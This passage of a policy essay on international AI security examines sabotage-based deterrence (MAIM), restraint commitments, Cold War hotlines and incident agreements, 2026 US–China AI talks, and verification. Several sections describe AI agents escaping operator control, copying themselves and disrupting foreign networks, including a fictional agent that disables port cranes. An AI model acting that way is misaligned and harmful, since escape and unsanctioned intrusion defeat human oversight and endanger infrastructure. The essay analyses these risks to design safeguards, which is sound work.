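States may also have little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis, who thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the recursion proved faster. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on forecasts about something that has never happened.

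### Whether sabotage would only cause a delay

A state whose data centre is destroyed can rebuild it or train its models elsewhere. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. This makes sabotage threats a weak deterrent. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values winning the race at 100, must spend 5 on the attempt and gets nothing for stopping. Racing is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5 percent, so the threat would deter it only if sabotage were at least 95 percent certain to work.

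Now suppose that the state can stop in return for its rival stopping too, and that it values this agreement at 20. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25 percent, so a threat that is 75 percent likely to work is enough to deter it. An agreement makes deterrence much easier because the state would lose its benefits by racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats are useful even against a state that keeps racing. Such a state, they say, has to spend money on protection instead of research, and may choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refuses all inspections and negotiations, its rivals learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that mutual threats would push states towards enforceable agreements. These arguments answer the objection that a delay is worthless, but not the objection that a determined state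 would keep racing.

Sabotage may also put the attacker in the lead. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and a Chinese attack sets the American project back nine months. China now leads by three months, and the United States has the same reason to attack that China had. The attack makes both sides safer only if China slows down as well. Delaney thinks it might, because a government worried enough about superintelligence to attack would probably accept limits on its own work.

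### Whether sabotage would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem. The United States has not ruled out a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, so China's leaders might risk American domination rather than attack an American data centre. If US leaders expected that choice, they would not take China's threats seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not rely on retaliation, since a state sabotages a project before it becomes a threat. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about retaliation by the state whose project was attacked. Their better answer is that a state can begin with mild sabotage and leave time to negotiate before escalating. But even mild sabotage could be misread. Dormant code at a power plant that supplies a data centre could look like preparation for an attack on the whole grid.

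They also suggest that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. But under current law, a missile strike on a data centre is a use of force, and training an AI model is not an armed attack that would justify such a strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. That may be true, but a laboratory that expects foreign sabotage is more likely to blame a rival for damage done by its own stray AI agents.

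Delaney has put rough probabilities on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay US development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these figures gives four outcomes:

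| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney reports only the last figure, as the chance that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. The 17 percent matters as much, because it covers the cases where sabotage leads to a continued race or a war. All these numbers are one researcher's judgement. Lowering each of his three estimates by ten points would reduce the chance of success to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 percent.

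### How far nuclear deterrence is a guide

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence in that each side's safety depends partly on its own vulnerability. If one side could protect its project completely, it could race without fear of sabotage, just as a perfect missile defence would have let a nuclear power attack without fear of retaliation.

The resemblance is weaker in a crisis:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threats against AI projects |
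|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | A judgement about a rival's progress |
| Whether a state can afford to wait | Yes, if enough of its weapons would survive an attack | Perhaps not, since the rival may finish or hide its project |
| How sure the response is to work | Almost certain to cause terrible damage | Unknown, and the rival may rebuild |
| Whether both sides understand the threat | Yes, after decades of experience | Not yet |

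Threats to sabotage AI projects differ from nuclear deterrence most in the risk of waiting. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can take time to check an alarm because it will still be able to retaliate later. A state that fears a rival's AI may think it will soon be too late to stop the project, which gives it a reason to act on poor evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems have different structures. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison is closer but less reassuring. Less than six months after they wrote, the United States and Israel launched a major assault on Iran, and Iran's attacks on neighbouring countries included the strikes on Amazon's data centres.

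### Promising restraint instead

The United States could try to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, rather than accept limits on its lead. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this strategy in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They don't claim it is the best option, but they object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust between rivals without considering how a state might earn it.

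Restraint is most likely to work if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then destroy the rival's independence. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent. If the government would start a war only when the danger was above 8 percent, the United States could prevent one by lowering the third estimate from 40 percent to 30, which would bring the overall danger down to 7.5 percent. But if the rival were certain about the first two points, the United States would have to lower the third estimate to 8 percent or less.

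Two problems make American promises hard to believe. A country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation or about penalties that seem large today. Its intentions could also change if new leaders take office or if power changes the current ones. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't solve either problem, since an aggressive government would also pay to avoid an attack until it was strong enough not to fear one.

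Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would make aggression harder or less worthwhile later. They suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Each measure is weak alone, but several together might reassure a rival that was already unsure about the threat. Developers can't yet guarantee that a model will follow such a document, and a rival would struggle to check that there was no secret model without the same limits.

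A more ambitious proposal is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Losing the chips would be a real penalty if the United States could not recover them by force and did not have enough chips at home. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

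Restraint also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM, that the United States will misuse powerful AI. A rival worried that the United States could lose control of the AI would need evidence that the project was safe, whatever it believed about American intentions.

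## Preparing communication channels and agreements between rivals

A government that loses control of an AI agent may have to explain this to a rival that already thinks it is under attack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and over three decades they agreed on ways to warn each other while remaining enemies. These agreements were confidence-building measures, which lower the risk that rivals will misread each other. Fujimoto and Benz contrast them with traditional arms control, which limits weapons. They think it may be too early to limit military AI, because countries are still working out what they want from it, and suggest confidence-building measures as an alternative.

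### Five Cold War arrangements

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline agreement of June 1963 gave the two governments a direct teleprinter link. Each leader wrote in his own language and the other side translated, which gave both time to think. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

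The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked a US Navy ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war, though nobody knows what they would have done.

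A hotline would also work for AI incidents, but leaders would need information to share on it. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, whereas a president whose country's AI agent has escaped may not know that the agent exists. The hotline would need a support team that can question AI companies and military cyber units within minutes.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents covers events that could look like the start of a war. Each side must immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. The state whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless.

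There is little public evidence of how the 1971 agreement would perform in an emergency. An incident in 1995 shows how a notice can fail. Norway had told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. A notice about an AI agent would likewise have to reach the people monitoring the networks, not just a foreign ministry.

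The clause on interference could already apply to an AI agent in a Russian or American warning system, but China is not a party to the agreement. To cover escaped agents in general, the agreement would need a new definition of a reportable incident. It would also have to account for copying, because an operator that deletes one copy of an agent may not know that others exist.

In the 1960s, US and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. An American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other, prohibited simulated attacks, and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

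The evidence that this agreement worked is better than for most of the others. US officials reported that dangerous encounters became much rarer, and the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain some of the improvement, but not why the arrangement lasted after relations worsened.

The Incidents at Sea rules are hard to apply to AI agents because they depend on each captain being able to see whose ship is approaching. AI agents don't show who operates them, and no intelligence service would put an identifier on an agent it uses for spying. The agreement's annual meetings would be easier to copy. Officers from two cyber commands could compare records of the past year's incidents without settling who was to blame for each one.

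In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Arms treaties were about to require a steady flow of notices, which neither government wanted to send through the leaders' hotline. Staff are on duty day and night and exchange messages in agreed formats, so the receiving officer knows at once what each message is about.

The centres have kept working even when relations were very bad. They carried more than 25,000 notices under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear forces and expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia used the centres to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

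This model probably needs the least change for AI. The centres would need a standard form for AI incidents, staff who can read an agent's logs, and a counterpart in Beijing. They would also need information from companies. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies are driving AI development, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. A government can't report an escape that a company hasn't disclosed, so domestic law would have to require companies to tell their government promptly.

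The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities extended the idea of safe conduct to land and air. It covers four dangers:

- troops or aircraft that stray into the other side's territory
- lasers that could injure people or damage equipment
- actions that hamper operations in areas where both sides have agreed to take special care
- interference with command-and-control networks that could cause injury or damage

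The agreement gave commanders on the spot radio frequencies and set phrases for contacting each other, and they were supposed to end the dangerous activity. It took effect in January 1990, when the Cold War was nearly over, so there is little evidence of how it would have worked in a crisis.

Of the five agreements, this one comes closest to covering what a stray AI agent might do, such as entering foreign territory by mistake or disrupting a command network. But it may not cover an agent that quietly copies files from such a network, because copying may cause no damage. The remedy also depends on the intruder following an order to turn back, as a lost pilot can, but an escaped agent may have no working link to its operator.

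### What happened to the cyber agreements

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or attack the emergency teams that respond to cyberattacks, and they should help other states that ask for it. The UN General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report.

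In December of that year, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norms gave governments a shared standard for criticising the attack but did not prevent it. They also lacked the practical parts of the Incidents at Sea agreement, such as fixed signals and a yearly meeting to review incidents. In 2024, the UN opened a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident.

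In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three channels for communicating about cyber threats. Their cyber emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would relay urgent questions about cyber incidents, and a telephone line would connect a senior White House official with one in Russia's Security Council.

On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election, which was eight days away. By then, Russian intelligence had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. Officials saw no large attack on voting systems on election day, but it is unclear whether the warning helped prevent one.

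In April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Oleg Khramov of the Russian Security Council said that Washington had closed the cyber link. Missile notices continued because both countries still wanted to avoid mistaking a launch for a nuclear attack. The benefit of cyber messages was less certain, because asking about a deliberate attack may achieve nothing and may show the attacker how much the victim knows.

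An AI channel would have the same weakness in deliberate attacks. It is more likely to work in accidents, since a state whose agent has escaped has an interest in being believed. Even then, the channel would probably last longer as part of an arrangement that both sides already needed, such as the nuclear centres, than as a separate link that leaders could close as a diplomatic gesture.

### Proposals for AI

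In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. They were mainly concerned with autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles that might meet a rival's forces with no human crew there to judge the situation. States would agree on how such machines should behave, so that each side could predict what the other's machines would do. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of some areas.

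The proposal suits drone boats in the South China Sea better than AI agents inside a hospital's network. States could tell each other that their drone boats will keep a fixed distance from crewed ships, and each side could check this because other vessels can locate and film the boats. It would be harder to see whether AI agents on networks were following such rules, and publishing the exact rules could help an enemy provoke or evade the agents.

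A duty to promptly report accidental releases would address stray agents more directly. It would extend the 1971 agreement from nuclear accidents to agents that leave their operator's control and could harm another country. The main difficulty is that operators may not notice an escape quickly. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to recognise the agents as its own, and a deadline that starts when the operator notices the escape would not have helped during that week.

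States should therefore also agree to answer enquiries. A victim could send the intruder's network addresses, file fingerprints and account names to a foreign government and ask whether they match any agent there. The foreign government would have companies search their records and report within, say, 24 hours which ones they had searched. This could uncover an accident that the operator had missed.

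Researchers have also called for a ban on attacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Such a ban would benefit every nuclear-armed state, but entanglement makes it hard to write, because an attacker may not know that a satellite shared by nuclear and conventional forces is off limits. States could tell rivals which systems serve nuclear forces, but the list would also identify valuable targets.

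A ban on damage alone would still allow spies into a rival's networks, and victims can't easily tell spying software from preparation for an attack. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but intelligence services might well refuse to give up that source of information. In the meantime, each state could, without a treaty, require its leader's approval and a written risk assessment before its agents enter a rival's military communications.

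In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't define control or include a way to check compliance. It would allow an AI system to select the intelligence and recommend a launch, as long as a president approved the launch. The statement is still useful because officials in both countries can cite it when someone proposes to automate the final decision.

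### The US–China talks in late 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026 for what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too.

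The incident channel became official at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced it and another round of talks in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement was "light on details".

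ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' texts. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The administration uses its term for AI generally, so the difference may only be in wording. But neither quoted text defines an incident. A duty officer would need to know whether the channel covers a cheap open-weight agent that criminals are running, or only an accident with an advanced model.

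Bessent described the purpose more fully before the November summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he did not give a start date for the channel or explain how the two sides would handle alerts.

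After the summit, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The difference matters for cyber operations, because an agent that disables 20 foreign servers in a minute is clearly making military decisions, but a government might not call the operation major.

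China's account of the same meeting is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. Bessent may still be right, since such summaries leave things out, but a commitment that only one side has described publicly is a weak basis for action in a crisis. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

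Even a fully equipped channel works only if someone answers. The United States and China set up a hotline between their defence ministries in 2008, but after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has often withheld military contact when displeased. The AI channel might avoid this if technical staff exchange messages every week, because refusing a routine message would then be conspicuous.

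### The United Nations

The UN talks involve many more countries but had produced less by late 2026. A conference on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the text. The text left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

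Those rules might not help with AI agents that attack computers anyway, since the talks are about weapons such as drones that choose whom to kill. A newer UN forum has a wider scope. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes it as another place to discuss norms for military uses of AI generally.

Governments disagree about the UN's role even outside military matters. On 25 November a UN committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance, with 79 members in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining. The resolution concerns non-military uses (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The United States and the European Union had objected to it. Some poorer countries also suspect that safety rules will restrict their access to technology. Pakistan told the Security Council in September that such measures must not become "instruments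 of denial".

A worldwide agreement on incident notices therefore seems a long way off, but the UN could still help with incidents that involve several countries. For example, an AI agent that escapes in California might run on servers in Ireland and damage a port in Brazil. A hotline between Washington and Beijing wouldn't reach Ireland or Brazil, but the US government could use the UN's directory of cyber contacts to find someone to call in each country.

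### A sample notice for an escaped agent

In the fictional port case, a company in a rival state may have lost control of a test agent that then disabled the port's cranes. Suppose the company discovers the escape at 09:40. Its government might send the port's government this notice at 10:25.

| Item | Sample entry | Why it is included |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | National duty centre, first notice, 10:25 UTC. Call back on the agreed line to confirm | Anyone could forge an email |
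| Event | A company's test agent left its practice network at about 02:10. We have found no order from a state body to attack you | Separates what the sender knows from what it is still checking |
| Task | The agent was told to find files named "flag" | Helps the victim predict where it will go next |
| Known reach | One port operator in your country. Three copies found, and there may be more | Warns against assuming that the danger is over |
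| Identifying marks | Server addresses, account names and file fingerprints, attached | Lets the victim search its own logs |
| Action taken | The company closed the agent's accounts at 09:55. Two rented servers are still running | Shows what the victim must still block |
| Advice | Disconnect the crane controllers from outside networks and cancel the listed credentials | Helps limit the damage |
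| Unknown | How the agent got out, what it copied, and whether anyone else has a copy | Makes later corrections less suspicious |
| Next message | 12:25, then every two hours until both sides agree to stop | Silence might otherwise look like deception |

The first notice should go out within an hour of the operator confirming that its agent has reached outside systems, without waiting for an explanation of the escape, which may take weeks. The sender can withhold the model's weights, its source code and details of any unpatched flaw, because stopping the agent doesn't require them.

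The notice should go to the victim country's duty centre, which passes it to the port and to military cyber staff. The sender should also contact the companies hosting the agent's servers. If those servers are in a third country, that country's government needs a copy too. The sender must say clearly that it isn't attributing every attack that resembles the agent's work to the agent, because criminals may have copied the agent, or may imitate it once they learn of the escape.

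A state might still prefer to say nothing. A notice could expose a secret project or invite demands for compensation, and the rival might try to capture a copy of the agent instead of deleting it. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would suffer 10 units of harm from disclosure and 100 if the victim blamed it for a deliberate attack. A self-interested state would then stay silent if it thought the chance of being traced and blamed was below 10 percent.

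The parties could change that calculation by agreeing that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility and that they won't publish its technical details. If this halved the harm from disclosure to 5, sending a notice would be worthwhile whenever the chance of blame exceeded 5 percent. Better attribution would also help, because it makes silence riskier.

The victim might not believe the notice, because a state that had ordered the attack could send the same message as a cover story, with false logs. Before any notice arrives, the port's analysts put the probability of an accident at 60 percent and of a state attack at 25 percent, or odds of 2.4 to 1. Suppose a government whose company had caused an accident would send a notice half the time, and one that had ordered an attack would send a false notice 20 percent of the time. The notice is then 2.5 times as likely after an accident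 as after an attack, which raises the odds of an accident over an attack to 6 to 1.

The odds of innocence would rise much more if the notice arrived before the cranes failed and included a working way to stop the agent, because a guilty state would be giving up its own attack. If a guilty state would do that only 2 percent of the time, and an innocent one would manage it half the time, the odds would become 60 to 1. The offer proves little once the damage is done, since an attacker that has got what it wanted loses nothing by stopping. A quick notice is therefore more believable than a detailed one that arrives late.

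### Which agreements need inspection

States can keep some agreements out of self-interest, while others depend on detecting violations. The table groups the main proposals by what would make states comply.

| Agreement | Reason to comply without inspection | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Neither side wants to fight over an accident | Whether test messages get an answer |
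| Notice of escaped agents | Silence risks retaliation if the victim traces the agent | Only the incidents it discovers for itself |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Leaders want to control their own weapons | Very little, since the software is secret |
| No attacks on NC3 | An attack could start a nuclear war | Intrusions that the victim detects |
| Limits on large AI training runs | Weak, if a lead seems decisive | Data centres, chips and electricity use, with access |
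| Ban on autonomous cyber agents | Weak, because they are useful and easy to hide | Almost nothing before an attack |

Fujimoto and Benz give an example of how physical measurement helped nuclear inspectors. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart without opening the missiles by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

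AI software has no equivalent of those neutrons. Researchers have methods for examining a neural network's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The same model can write harmless code or attack a power grid, depending on its instructions, so inspectors would have to judge what it might do later in a setting they never see.

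Software is easy to move as well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Suppose a state hides one banned weapon at one of 20 sites, and inspectors visit five new sites each year. They will find the weapon within four years if it can't be moved, but they may never find it if it is software and the state has a day's warning of each visit.

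Inspectors could record the digital fingerprint of an approved model and later confirm that a file still matches it, but this solves only a small part of the problem. They would also need to know that the weapon is running only that file, since a state could show them the approved version and install a different one later that day. Tamper-resistant hardware might make a switch harder, if both sides trusted its maker.

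Large training runs are easier to inspect because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of power. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a site's electricity use with its declared work. These checks might support a limit on the biggest projects, but would miss the small models that many cyber agents use.

Agreements about behaviour can sometimes work without inspectors, because victims notice violations. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The US security firm FireEye, which investigated many such thefts, reported the following year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply. The fall had begun in mid-2014, though, so the agreement can't have caused all of it, and the United States later accused China of breaking its promise. Outsiders could still see some of the intrusions,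 whereas a ban on possessing cyber agents would give them nothing comparable to count.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested an order for such agreements at the Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He would then add ways to verify commitments, followed by a global alert system. But an alert system needs less verification than a weapons ban, so governments have no reason to leave it until last.

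The United States and China could test their new channel with a drill before either has a real accident to report. One duty centre would send a notice about a fictional AI escape, without warning the staff on the other side, and both would time how long the notice took to reach someone who could disconnect a server. Each message would need a clear, authenticated exercise label so that nobody mistook it for a real attack. If the notice took nine hours to reach that person, the two governments could fix the delay without revealing anything about their models.
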